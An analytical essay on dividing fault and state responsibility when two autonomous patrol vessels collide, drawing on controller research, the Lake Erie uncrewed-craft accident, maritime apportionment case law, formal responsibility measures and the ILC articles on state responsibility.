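The two kinds of training look almost equal in the first row because the rule never applied in most random encounters. A state could advertise its patrol boats as "96% compliant" even if their system broke the rule in more than a fifth of the cases where it applied. Even the best version in the study broke the rule in more than a quarter of the hard cases.

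The ships that complied better with the rules reached their destinations less often. In the random encounters, ships trained against the search arrived 44 to 47% of the time, compared with 75% for the ordinary ship. A navy that needs its boat to arrive on time therefore has a reason to prefer the less compliant one. The researchers suggest adding a separate safeguard that takes over when the learned controller's next action would be unlawful, but they leave a version for continuous steering to future work.

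In the search, the other vessel had to obey its own duties, such as holding its course and speed in a crossing, so that any violation was the learning ship's fault. That makes the test fair, but the training leaves out behaviour like B's turn to port in the middle of the encounter. If State A had trained vessel A the same way, A might have handled a law-abiding B well but had no useful response to the turn B actually made. All of these results also come from simulations of two vessels on an open sea.

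### Monitoring under uncertainty

A vessel at sea has only estimates of position and speed, and waves move both boats. Dietrich and colleagues tried to build that uncertainty into live monitoring. Their method calculates a region containing nearly all the positions and speeds the other vessel could plausibly reach over the next few moments, then finds the highest and lowest margin for each test within that region, which gives a range instead of a single value. If the whole range is positive, the encounter is under way. If it is all negative, there is no encounter, and if it straddles zero, the result is inconclusive.

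Calculating the region reliably takes many trial runs, which are expensive to carry out on water. The researchers therefore measured real disturbances in a limited set of experiments and used them to simulate the rest of the runs. They treated every disturbance between the observed extremes as equally likely. The model excludes waves larger than any in the experiments, so the statistical guarantee does not cover them.

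They tested the monitor in simulation and on model vessels 1.0 and 2.6 metres long in waves of varying strength. The models' target speed was only 0.1 metres per second, and an encounter had to persist from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds into the prediction. The monitor detected risk more reliably than an ordinary temporal-logic monitor and a common measure of collision risk, especially in waves. The tests did not measure its performance on a patrol boat at 16 knots.

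Under Rule 7, a vessel whose range of estimates includes zero must assume a risk of collision. A program that waits until the whole range is positive before acting breaks that rule, however sophisticated its statistics. The *Grounding Prevention* program errs toward caution by treating the other vessel as large enough to cover the worst error in that vessel's estimated position and velocity. This suits a give-way vessel, but it could make a stand-on vessel swerve when the rules require it to hold its course. B's turn to port may have started that way.

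### Ranked duties for several vessels

In October 2026 Lercher and colleagues proposed a way to decide which duty a vessel should set aside when it cannot fulfil all of them. A regulator first ranks the legal concerns. Avoiding a collision ranks above the duties to give way and stand on, because Rule 2 puts it first. The regulator can leave two concerns unranked where the law does not specify which matters more.

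For each encounter, software lists the duties each vessel has to every other vessel and scores each one. A fulfilled duty scores zero and a breach scores below zero, with worse breaches scoring lower. The software scores a collision by the vessels' relative speed. A vessel may do worse on a lower-ranked duty to do better on a higher-ranked one, but when neither duty outranks the other, a gain in one cannot make up for a loss in the other.

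A set of manoeuvres is legal if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no vessel could have done better by the ranking, given what the others did. Owners can add private aims such as saving fuel, but Lercher and colleagues prove that these aims can only narrow the choice among legal outcomes.

The vessels still have to agree on the same outcome. In one method, each vessel broadcasts every solution acceptable to it, and they all adopt the best one that appears on every list. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of vessels. In the other method, a draft plan passes from vessel to vessel, and each revises its own part until no vessel makes further changes. In tests, this took about three rounds, though finding the best plan sometimes meant trying up to 20 different starting points.

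Lercher and colleagues tried the system on seven encounters of two to four vessels. They could certify that every rule violation in the agreed plans was either forced by another duty of higher or unranked priority or unavoidable with the manoeuvres available. In every case they tested, they could also use public information alone to identify vessels that broke the ranking.

An inquiry into the collision between A and B would benefit from distinguishing a forced breach from a chosen one. If State A blamed a fishing boat for its vessel's late turn, investigators could ask whether any available manoeuvre, including slowing down, would have kept clear of both the boat and B. But the answer depends on vessel A's capabilities, which navies keep secret, though they are public for a simulated ship. Rival patrols also do not send each other draft plans. The method can detect a circular ranking, but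 someone must first write the ranking, and no regulator has authority over both states.

### The Lake Erie collision

The research above assumes that a vessel watches for traffic. An uncrewed research craft on Lake Erie was not doing so when a 45-foot motor boat ran over it at about 20 knots, at about 7.12 pm on 10 August 2024. The craft, a SeaTrac SP-48 belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), was 15.7 feet long, with about a foot of hull above the water. It jammed in one of the boat's propellers, and the boat's operator was thrown to the deck and slightly hurt. The research craft, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and the boat needed about $100,000 of repairs.

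The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the Lake Erie collision in October 2026. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the uncrewed craft was in "adapted hold" mode, which returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. It could not assess traffic or take avoiding action. By the field's definitions, it was automated rather than autonomous. A remote pilot was supposed to supply the judgement it lacked, but *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that he was working from home and that the craft's navigation cameras were off. The investigators concluded that poor visibility and inadequate monitoring had left the craft without a proper lookout.

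The motor boat's operator was not especially vigilant either. Swanson (2026) notes in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* that the boat's radar mast was folded down and that he was not monitoring the radio or a chart plotter. None of this broke the equipment rules for a boat of that size. The operator had six decades of experience, but the waves were three feet high and the uncrewed craft showed only one foot of hull, so the NTSB thought he had little chance of seeing it.

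The reports differ on whether electronics would have helped. Schuler writes that radar and the automatic identification system (AIS) on local pleasure boats were unlikely to detect the craft, while The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have revealed it. The most likely explanation is that the craft was transmitting an AIS signal that few nearby boats could receive. The motor boat had no AIS, and its radar might not have helped much because the craft's fibreglass hull reflected little of the radar signal.

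The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the US Coast Guard to set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, covering visibility and collision avoidance, and to write them into federal regulations. It asked NOAA to make its craft visible enough for the waters where they operate, to test whether other boaters can detect them, and to match remote monitoring to each craft's actual level of autonomy, operating mode and location. It asked the manufacturer, SeaTrac, to make the SP-48 easier to see as far as practicable.

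The Coast Guard had already been working on the subject for years. Swanson quotes the NTSB's account of a circular drafted in September 2020 and an instruction in draft since July 2021. The Coast Guard had published neither by the time of the report.

CHIRP, a confidential incident-reporting programme, describes a case similar to Lake Erie in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. A workboat near a wind farm was heading into the glare of the sun when it hit a low-lying uncrewed craft. The craft sank immediately, and the workboat reached port but needed significant repairs.

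These accidents suggest a mundane explanation for B's turn of 20 degrees to port, though neither government is likely to offer it. A boat on a preset route turns when it reaches a waypoint, whatever is nearby, so B may have been starting the next leg of its patrol. From A, the turn would have looked the same as a bad decision or a deliberate one. After the Lake Erie accident, the Coast Guard could ask about the craft's operation, lighting and collision avoidance system, as NOAA (2024) recorded two days later, and the craft belonged to another arm of the same government. State A can ask State B the same questions but should not expect an answer.

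### What the MASS Code adds

The MASS Code establishes who is captain of a ship with no crew on board, which the collision regulations never had to do. According to IMO, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. During the negotiations, slides from the U.S. Coast Guard set out the position that only one remote operations centre should be responsible for a ship at any moment. One master might be responsible for several ships at once, under conditions still to be settled.

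As Lercher and colleagues note, the Code requires autonomous ships to comply with the collision regulations. It also calls for human oversight and control, but an override helps only if the person holding it is paying attention. The pilot on Lake Erie might not have used an override even if he'd had one, because nothing prompted him to look. For A and B, the formula above leaves little more than two minutes between the start of the encounter and the deadline for turning. A master responsible for five vessels could easily spend that time attending to another one.

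The Code is experimental for now. IMO's safety committee was due to begin planning in December 2026 for a period in which governments try it out and report back. Work on the binding version is scheduled for 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030.

The Code covers only cargo ships that fall under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. That chapter excludes warships and, generally, cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage, so the Code covers neither a 15.7-foot research craft nor a naval patrol boat. State B could still cite the Code as evidence of what careful operators do, but State A would reply that governments wrote it for large merchant ships and deliberately excluded vessels like its own.

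### Whether to change the machines or the rules

Some American writers want new rules because the present ones give rivals an excuse to seize uncrewed craft. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute notes that when the Chinese navy seized a US uncrewed surveillance craft in December 2016, China's defence ministry said it had a duty to do so to stop the device from endangering navigation. Iran used the same reasoning when it seized a US Navy uncrewed vessel in 2022. Both states returned the craft, but the one Iran had held was missing sensitive camera equipment. The article predicts that such seizures will continue until the law clearly defines the status of uncrewed craft.

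The excuse has some legal basis. Swanson describes a study by a Coast Guard officer who argued that uncrewed vessels do not comply with the rules on keeping a proper watch. If "sight and hearing" means a human's, A and B were both in breach from the moment they left harbour, and the lookout rule cannot be used to distinguish between them. It makes more sense to read the rule as a standard of performance and ask whether a vessel's sensors, software and remote staff together detected what a competent lookout would have noticed. The Lake Erie craft fails that test however "sight" is defined.

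The opposing view is that uncrewed craft should fit within the existing rules. An article in U.S. Coast Guard Proceedings reports that the consensus at the time favoured further discussion of how these craft could operate within the present regulations. It also warns that treating uncrewed systems as vessels would raise awkward questions, such as whether a powered buoy is also a vessel. The Coast Guard's instruction to its officers, *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations*, avoids the problem by referring to "vessels or systems". Lercher and colleagues also cite an IMO review which found that the regulations should keep as much of their content as possible when adapted for autonomous ships.

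The *Proceedings* article asks whether uncrewed craft deserve a preferred status under Rule 18, alongside fishing boats and vessels that cannot manoeuvre. That status would be a bad idea in contested waters. The rule mostly favours vessels that have trouble getting out of the way, whereas many uncrewed boats can turn more sharply than the ships around them. A state could also send out dozens of cheap boats and oblige everybody else to steer around them. If uncrewed craft always had to give way instead, other crews would need to recognise them at night.

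A new signal is easier to defend, because a light or radio message showing that a vessel is steering itself would inform other crews without changing who has to keep clear. The failures on Lake Erie also show a greater need for equipment standards than for new steering rules, because the craft needed to be easier to see and a person or system on its side needed to be keeping a lookout.

A separate category would not help assign fault between A and B, because both would belong to it and the ordinary crossing rule would still determine which of them should have turned.

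## Dividing fault between two vessels

Vessel A turned too late and vessel B turned the wrong way, so both broke the collision regulations. Courts developed separate rules for sharing the cost, which the regulations do not cover.

### From equal halves to shares of blame

For centuries, when both ships were at fault, each side bore half the total loss. Justice Stewart (1975), in *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc*, reports that most commentators trace the practice to the Laws of Oléron, a sea code of about 1150. Under that code, when a moving ship struck one at anchor, the two owners shared the damage equally, provided the moving ship's captain and crew swore the collision was an accident. English courts later applied the equal split when both ships were to blame. In 1824 the House of Lords confirmed this rule, overruling a Scottish court that had divided the damages by degree of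 blame.

An equal split works well enough when the faults are similar or nobody can measure them. Otherwise the owner of a ship with a trivial fault pays half the cost of a collision caused mainly by the other crew's recklessness. American judges sometimes avoided this by ignoring the smaller fault, which meant that the owner of the ship slightly at fault paid nothing.

In 1910 a group of maritime states agreed on a different rule in Brussels. The English text is in the UK Treaty Series' *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913). Under Article 3, if only one vessel is at fault, it is liable for all the damage. Under Article 4, if both are at fault, liability is apportioned, so each is liable "in proportion to the degree of the faults respectively committed". Liability is split equally only if the faults are equal or a court cannot establish their degrees.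 According to Rares's *The Collision Convention 1910*, most maritime nations adopted these rules during the twentieth century, through legislation or court decisions.

The United States did not ratify the convention, and its courts kept the equal split until the *Reliable Transfer* case. One night in 1968, a coastal tanker ran aground outside New York Harbor. The Coast Guard had failed to keep a breakwater light working, but the captain had also turned without checking his position, despite having a chart and radar. The trial judge put 25% of the fault on the Coast Guard and 75% on the tanker, but had to make each bear half the loss. The Supreme Court unanimously replaced the equal split with liability in proportion to fault.

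The convention does not cover A and B because Article 11 excludes "ships of war" and government ships "appropriated exclusively to a public service". The two states could still agree to use its rule, and courts have applied the same rule to a warship whose government consented.

In August 2017 the crew of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* lost control of its steering in the Singapore Strait, and the ship crossed the path of the tanker *Alnic*. Ten sailors died in the collision. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a division of fault of 80% to the destroyer and 20% to the tanker, under Singapore's version of the proportionate rule (*In the Matter of Energetic Tank, Inc*, 2024). The United States had claimed for the damage to its ship, and American law let the tanker's owner counterclaim for damage to the tanker. But the government successfully invoked sovereign immunity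 when the owner asked it to contribute to any compensation for the injured sailors. A state that consents to apportionment can therefore choose which losses its consent covers.

### What the shares mean in money

Suppose the collision costs State A $10 million and State B $4 million. The total loss is $14 million. If A is 60% to blame and B 40%, State A should bear $8.4 million and State B $5.6 million. State B has already lost $4 million, so it pays State A the remaining $1.6 million. In general,

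payment from B to A = (B's share × A's loss) − (A's share × B's loss)

which here is (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 4) = 1.6. A negative result means that State A pays.

| Finding | State A bears ($m) | State B bears ($m) | Payment ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 7.0 | 7.0 | B pays A 3.0 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 8.4 | 5.6 | B pays A 1.6 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 9.8 | 4.2 | B pays A 0.2 |
| A 80%, B 20% | 11.2 | 2.8 | A pays B 1.2 |
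| Cause in doubt | 10.0 | 4.0 | None |

State A receives money until its share of the blame passes 10/14, or about 71%, because its vessel suffered most of the damage. The damage was even more uneven in the *McCain* case, at $185 million for the destroyer and $442,445 for the tanker, so the tanker's owner owed about $36.6 million before interest despite bearing only 20% of the fault. TradeWinds reported that the trial judge acknowledged this "counterintuitive reality".

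The last row of the table comes from Article 2 of the convention, under which each side bears its own loss if the cause "is left in doubt". If both sides are known to be at fault but their shares can't be measured, the loss is split equally instead. The difference is worth $3 million to State A. State B does better if nobody finds out what happened, because it would then pay nothing instead of $1.6 million. Adopting the convention unchanged would therefore give the state with the cheaper damage a reason to withhold its records.

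### Who has to prove that a fault mattered

In June 1869 the steamer *Pennsylvania* was travelling at seven knots through dense fog, about 200 miles from Sandy Hook, near New York, when it cut the British sailing ship *Mary Troop* in two. Six people drowned. The *Mary Troop* had been moving slowly and ringing a bell, which was the signal for a ship not under way, although the law required it to sound a foghorn. Its owners argued that the bell could be heard at least as far away as a foghorn.

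In *The Pennsylvania*, from its 1873 term, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to compare bells with foghorns. It held that a ship that breaks a rule intended to prevent collisions must show that its breach "could not have been" a cause, not merely that it probably was not. The *Mary Troop*'s owners could not show this, so they had to bear half the loss. The Privy Council in London, hearing the cargo owners' claim on less evidence, had blamed the steamer alone.

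Article 6 of the 1910 convention abolished "all legal presumptions of fault", but the United States was not a party to it and kept the *Pennsylvania* rule. Stewart criticised how the rule worked when damages were divided equally, because a minor breach could make a ship liable for half of them. The 1975 judgment ended the automatic equal split but did not overrule the presumption.

A presumption of this kind would work badly between A and B. Suppose one of B's lights had failed. State B would have to prove that a working light could not have changed what A did. In 1873 the judges thought nobody could know what the steamer would have done if it had heard a horn. With software, an engineer might find out by replaying the encounter with the light switched on. If A's program took no account of lights, A's course would not change. But only State A could run that test, so State B would need its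 rival's help to meet its burden of proof.

The lookout rule would cause even more trouble. If it requires human eyes and ears, neither state could prove that a sailor on board would have noticed nothing useful. The convention's approach, with no presumption either way, works better when each state holds half the evidence.

### Weighing blame against causal effect

When courts set the percentages, they consider each fault's "causative potency", which is how much it contributed to the collision and to the damage, and its "blameworthiness", which is how serious it was. Teare, a former English admiralty judge, writes that English lawyers long thought only causative potency mattered, until courts established in the mid-1960s that blameworthiness counted too. In his judgment on the *Alexandra 1* and the *Ever Smart*, Teare (2022) assessed the two under separate headings before combining them.

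The Singapore High Court (2019) set out the usual guidance in a case about the ships *Mount Apo* and *Hanjin Ras Laffan*. The seriousness of a ship's faults matters more than their number. Breaking a duty that the collision regulations impose in a defined situation, such as a crossing, is usually serious. Creating a danger is usually worse than reacting badly to it, and a deliberate fault may be worse than an oversight. Judges often ask how many times more one ship is to blame than the other, then convert the answer into percentages.

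According to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the court put 60% of the fault on the *Mount Apo*, even though it was the stand-on vessel. The *Mount Apo* had entered a shipping lane at a shallow angle, which left the other captain unsure whether it was crossing. He should have given way, but instead he used the radio to propose a passing arrangement contrary to the regulations. The conversation took up 27 of the last 240 or so seconds before the collision.

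On this guidance, A should bear more of the blame than B, because it broke a clear duty and its delay created the danger B was reacting to. But B's turn to port turned a near miss into a collision, and the regulations specifically warn against such a turn. A division of 60 to 40 or 70 to 30 would be reasonable, though a court that took a harsher view of the port turn might choose 50 to 50.

Judges do disagree this much about the same collision. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Apportionment of Liability* (2023) describes a case in which a High Court judge assigned 70% of the liability to the ship whose breach had started the chain of events and 30% to the other. The Court of Appeal changed the split to 50 to 50. For A and B, the same change would raise State B's payment from $0.2 million to $3 million.

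### Mistakes made in a crisis

State B would probably argue that A caused the emergency and so cannot complain about how B responded. Lawyers call this the "agony of the moment" defence and trace it to the *Bywell Castle*, an English case of 1879. Under this defence, a ship whose misconduct puts another in extreme peril cannot blame the other for a wrong manoeuvre at the last moment.

Courts allow the defence only in narrow circumstances. It failed for the *Tian E Zuo*, an anchored ship that another vessel had caught by the anchor and dragged away. UK P&I Club's *"But for" test rejected* (2018) reports that the master had stopped his engines nine minutes before his ship struck a third vessel, which left him unable to control it. The court divided liability equally. According to the CMI Database, the court in another case called the *British Aviator*'s last-minute turn hard to port "seriously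 negligent", even though the other ship's changes of course had helped to put both ships in great danger.

B's position is weaker than that of a ship truly acting in the agony of the moment, because B turned more than two minutes before the impact, when a turn by A would still have prevented the collision. Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, argues that a stand-on vessel may depart from its duties only when doing so is necessary and proportionate. B could have held its course or turned to starboard.

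The *McCain* judgment also shows how finely a court can divide the final minutes. For 112 seconds after the destroyer signalled that it was out of control, the tanker was allowed but not required to manoeuvre, and the judges did not fault it for waiting. For the last 41 seconds it had a duty to act, and they faulted it for failing to slow effectively or turn. On this reasoning, State A could gain little by complaining that B waited too long to act.

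The defence is harder to apply to software because it exists partly to allow for human panic. A frightened officer with seconds to choose may choose badly, and judges with months to study the chart should not expect perfection. A program does not panic, and its designers had plenty of time to decide what it should do at a range of one mile, so B should not be able to use that part of the excuse. But a machine can also lack information. If B's sensors could barely detect A's late turn, as would have been the case on camera, a court should allow for that as it would for a human crew.

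### Whether a formula could set the percentages

Two governments that distrust each other's judges might prefer to divide fault by calculation. The simplest method is the but-for test, under which an event is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. Both errors pass the test, because the vessels would have missed each other if either A had turned early or B had held its course.

A's eventual turn is also a but-for cause of the collision, because B's turn alone would have prevented it. But A turned in an attempt to obey the rules, so the but-for test cannot distinguish a breach from an attempt to comply. Both governments' decisions to send out a patrol that night would also count as causes under this test.

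The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure with degrees in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define the responsibility of an event as

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the result depended on that event alone. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the winning voters was already decisive and scores 1.

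Chockler and Halpern's measure is useful for backup systems. Suppose vessel A's collision alarm was broken and its remote operator had left the desk, and that preventing the late turn required both a working alarm and an operator at the desk. Fixing either problem alone would not have prevented the turn, so neither was a cause under the but-for test. The measure gives each a score of 1/2.

The score is much less helpful for dividing fault between the two vessels. The collision already depended on A's delay and on B's port turn, so *k* is zero for both and each scores 1. The scores are not percentages, but dividing each by their total gives 50 to 50, the same as the old equal split. The result also depends on how one counts the errors. If State B listed A's failures to turn early, slow down and stop as three separate errors, each would score 1, and A's share would rise to 75%. Admiralty judges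 avoid this by refusing to treat the number of faults as decisive.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, can give unequal shares. It averages what each error adds over every order in which the errors could be introduced. Suppose we measure the effect by the miss distance:

| Error | Distance lost if the other vessel acts correctly | Distance lost if the other vessel also errs | Average |
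|---|---|---|---|
| A turns at 1 mile instead of 5 | 0.80 miles | 0.98 miles | 0.89 miles |
| B turns to port 12 minutes after the start | 0.02 miles | 0.20 miles | 0.11 miles |

This gives 89 to 11. But if we count only whether the vessels collided, the same method gives 50 to 50, because neither error would have caused a collision without the other. State B would insist on measuring distance and State A on counting collisions, and the mathematics cannot settle which measure is right.

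To reach a 60 to 40 split, somebody has to judge how far each vessel fell below the standard expected of it. Chockler and Halpern separately measure blame by averaging responsibility over the situations that an agent thought possible. For A and B, somebody would still have to decide whether to use what each vessel's software actually estimated or the information a careful vessel would have had. A formula could help the two states check which errors mattered, but they would have to agree on the standards first.

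### Whose fault is the vessel's fault?

"The vessel's fault" has always been shorthand for something people did. On the *McCain*, the Navy had installed a new touchscreen steering system about a year earlier, and the crew did not understand it. While transferring engine control to another console, they accidentally transferred steering too. The rudders returned to neutral and the ship began turning towards the tanker. Sailors then pressed an emergency button that they believed would send steering control to a station at the stern, but it gave control to whichever station it was pressed at.

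The court put 80% of the fault on the destroyer's side. To do so, it did not have to choose whether to blame the sailors, the captain who ordered the transfer, the Navy that had not trained the sailors or the designers of the console. The US safety board concentrated on the Navy's "lack of effective operational oversight", according to Claims Journal's *Tanker Owner Owes $44.6M over 2017 Fatal Crash with U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2022).

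The tanker had been on autopilot throughout. After the impact, the autopilot steered to bring it back on course, which helped drag its bow through more of the destroyer's hull. The judges attributed this to the crew, who had left the autopilot on for over a minute. That reasoning is harder to apply to vessel A, because nobody on board could have switched anything off. The remote operator may have had two minutes to intervene. Before that, a commander chose where to send the vessel, a designer chose how soon it would react to traffic, and a certifier may have approved it because of a high score in tests where the give-way rule seldom applied.

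One option is to judge a vessel only by comparing its conduct with that of a competent crew. The collision regulations exist partly for the benefit of approaching vessels, which, as the Singapore High Court noted, are entitled to assume that others will obey them. Vessel B needed vessel A to turn, whoever or whatever was steering A. Article 5 of the 1910 convention similarly makes a ship liable even for the fault of a pilot it was legally required to take on board, although the states postponed that article's effect. An external standard also needs much less evidence, because two reliable tracks could show that A turned late without anyone examining its software.

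The right standard is less clear. A program can track fifty vessels without tiring but may fail to recognise a fishing net. Holding it to the best human performance at every task would be harsh, but excusing whatever its design cannot do would let a navy escape blame by leaving out a microphone. The regulations already suggest a compromise by requiring lookout by "all available means". A vessel should meet the ordinary human standard and also use any better equipment it carries. However, this could penalise a state for fitting good sensors.

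The case for judging the people is that blameworthiness makes little sense without them. Software cannot be careless in the way an officer can, so a court that considers only what the machine did loses much of what separates a serious fault from a minor one. The *Alnic*'s crew falsely recorded in the ship's logs that they had stopped the engine before the collision and had been steering by hand. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the trial judge could treat these lies as a sign of how serious the underlying faults were. If State A altered vessel A's records, a tribunal should be able to take that into account too.

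American law also lets a shipowner cap its liability at the value of the ship and its freight if the owner had no part in the fault. The justification is that owners are usually far away and cannot control a captain at sea. The *Alnic*'s owner lost this protection because, three months before the collision, an inspector for the ship's manager had seen it sail through the same strait with too few people on the bridge, and the company did nothing. The justification is much weaker when software steers the ship, because the owner sets the vessel's reaction time before departure and can read its logs afterwards.

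But an inquiry into the people involved would require the evidence that rival navies are least willing to share, such as test results, settings and orders. It could also spread the blame so widely that everyone appears to have acted reasonably, or put it all on a junior operator who had two minutes to notice a problem that somebody else had designed into the system.

The external standard is the better way to divide the $14 million, because State B should not have to find out which office in State A chose the wrong number before it can recover anything. State A could still offer its internal records to argue for a smaller share, and proof that someone had ignored a warning could increase that share. State A needs to investigate its own people anyway, because if the fault was in the settings, every other boat using them will also turn too late.

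## When a state answers for its machine

Dividing the $14 million assumes that State A and State B must each answer for their vessels. The main text on when a state must do so is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of lawyers elected by the United Nations General Assembly to write down and develop international law. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law, which binds states without one.

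### Breach and attribution

Article 2 sets two conditions for responsibility. The conduct must count as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. A failure to act can meet both conditions. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about mines in its waters and had warned nobody.

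For A and B, the obligation would come from the collision regulations. UNCLOS, the 1982 law of the sea convention, requires states to make ships under their flag follow generally accepted rules for preventing collisions. In 2016, in a case the Philippines brought against China, an international tribunal found that Chinese government ships had broken the collision regulations, and therefore UNCLOS, by steering dangerously close to Philippine vessels near Scarborough Shoal in 2012. No collision occurred, but a state can breach an obligation without causing damage. An article published by SPIL Mumbai, an Indian student group, cites the ruling against a long list of Chinese practices, including ramming and the use of water cannon, but the tribunal's findings on the collision regulations covered only two incidents.

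State A could not defend itself by showing that vessel A met its own navy's standards. Under Article 3, a state's domestic law does not decide whether it has broken international law.

### Four versions of vessel A

Whether State A must answer for the way vessel A steered depends on who was running it.

| Who runs vessel A | Main rule | Does State A answer for the steering? |
|---|---|---|
| The navy | Article 4: a state answers for its organs | Yes, even if an operator disobeyed orders (Article 7) |
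| A contractor working for the navy | Article 5 if the law gives the company public powers; Article 8 if the navy instructs, directs or controls it | Probably, if the navy directs the patrol |
| A research body | Article 4 if it is a government agency | Yes for an agency, usually no for a private institute |
| An intruder who has hacked the navy's boat | Article 4 or 8, applied to whichever state the intruder works for | Probably not, but State A may answer for poor security |

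Article 4 covers every organ of the state and every rank within it, including the navy. Applying it to the navy's own boat is still harder than it looks, because a state can act only through people, according to the International Law Commission's commentary, and nobody in State A chose the moment when vessel A turned. Some scholars have concluded that a state can answer for a fully autonomous machine even without direct and effective control over what the machine did, and they have the better argument. People in State A's navy chose the boat's settings, sent it on patrol and left it to steer itself. Similarly, a navy that lays a mine is responsible for the explosion even if no sailor was there to set it off. A few scholars have concluded that direct and effective control is required, but a state could then reduce its liability by giving its operators less control.

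Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that some military AI may make it harder to hold individuals responsible. State B would not face that difficulty, because it has to connect the boat's conduct to State A but does not have to identify which officer or engineer made the mistake.

Article 7 covers people who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their rank and used means that Mexico had given them. Spain's government explained in 1898 that without such a rule, there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. State A therefore cannot avoid responsibility by saying that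 a remote operator ignored instructions. Software that departs from its instructions is better treated as faulty equipment, because Article 7 refers only to organs, persons and entities.

Contractors often do this work. The Pentagon said that civilian contractors were operating the underwater glider that China seized in 2016, according to AP's *China says it seized US Navy drone to ensure safety of ships*. Article 5 would cover a contractor if the law gave it public powers, as when a private firm guards prisoners, but a company that only measures water temperature has no such powers. State B would then have to show under Article 8 that the company acted on the navy's instructions or under its direction or control.

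The leading case on control is *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had paid and supplied the contra rebels and helped plan their operations, but the International Court of Justice held that the country would be responsible for the rebels' abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 a war crimes tribunal used a looser test, "overall control", in *Tadić*, though the International Law Commission points out that the tribunal was deciding a different question.

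If State A's navy hired a company to run vessel A, it presumably never told the company to turn late. The commentary states that a government giving lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. It suggests considering whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Avoiding other boats is part of any patrol, so a navy that directs the patrol should be held responsible for a bad turn. The case for holding it responsible would be much weaker if it only bought the company's data. If Lightfish, the Californian company's boat, had hit the Chinese destroyer in June 2026, China would have needed proof that the US government was directing the voyage.

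A state answers for research craft operated by its organs as it does for its warships, because Article 4 covers civilian organs as well as military ones. The NOAA craft on Lake Erie belonged to an organ of the United States, but a private university's craft would not. Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's craft. The company must also exercise public powers, or the state must use its control to bring about a particular result. A government that wants to avoid responsibility for a survey fleet therefore has a reason to put it in a company's name.

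### A hacked boat and the limits of force majeure

If an intruder took over vessel A and drove it into vessel B, the steering would be the intruder's conduct, and if the intruder worked for a third state, that state would be responsible for it. State B could still argue that State A had breached its own duty by leaving the vessel easy to hijack.

State A might plead force majeure under Article 23, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to comply, but not when compliance has merely become harder. The plea also fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or the state had accepted the risk.

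A state is responsible for injuries caused by its neglect, even when they are accidental. In 1906 a bullet from rifle practice on a French warship fatally wounded an American officer aboard the USS *Chattanooga* as it entered the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. The United States obtained reparation by arguing that the French officers in charge should have stopped the firing when the ship came into range. By the same reasoning, State A could not use a bug in its own software as an excuse. It would have a better case for force majeure if its boat had been hacked, but anyone who steers boats by radio knows that others may try to interfere, so State A would have to show that it had taken serious precautions.

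The burden of proof also affects which argument State A would choose. A claimant must normally prove that the other state is responsible, but a state that pleads an excuse must prove the excuse, partly because it is often the only one that knows the facts. State A would therefore do better to argue that the hacked boat's conduct was never its own, because State B would then have to prove a case about a network it cannot examine.

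### When both states contributed

Article 39 reduces what an injured state can recover if its own "wilful or negligent" conduct contributed to the damage. The article gives no percentages, but it can produce the same result as maritime law. If each state's claim is reduced by that state's share of the blame, State B again pays $1.6 million under a 60 to 40 split.

The calculation is more complicated when one vessel broke a rule without negligence. Suppose B turned to port because of a defect that no reasonable test would have found. State B might still be responsible for the breach, but State A could not use Article 39 to reduce what it owed State B, because the article requires a lack of due care by State B.

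### Whether fault is needed at all

The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intention or negligence. Only the state's act matters unless the obligation itself includes a mental element, as some do. Other obligations require a state only to take reasonable care.

Under the collision regulations, a vessel that must give way breaches that duty if it holds its course until the last minute, whatever its owner intended. But whether it kept a "proper lookout" and took the precautions required by ordinary seamanship depends on what a careful crew would have done. A tribunal would therefore end up considering care even if it said fault was irrelevant.

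A duty of due diligence requires only reasonable care. It usually applies when a state must prevent harm by people it does not fully control, such as the owners of private ships under its flag. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a state under such a duty must use adequate means and make the best possible efforts, but need not guarantee the result. It added that riskier activities require a higher standard.

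Suppose State A tested vessel A in thousands of realistic encounters, paid outsiders to look for flaws and corrected everything they found. An undiscovered flaw then makes the vessel turn late. State A owes compensation if it is responsible for any breach, but it may owe nothing if its duty was only to exercise due diligence.

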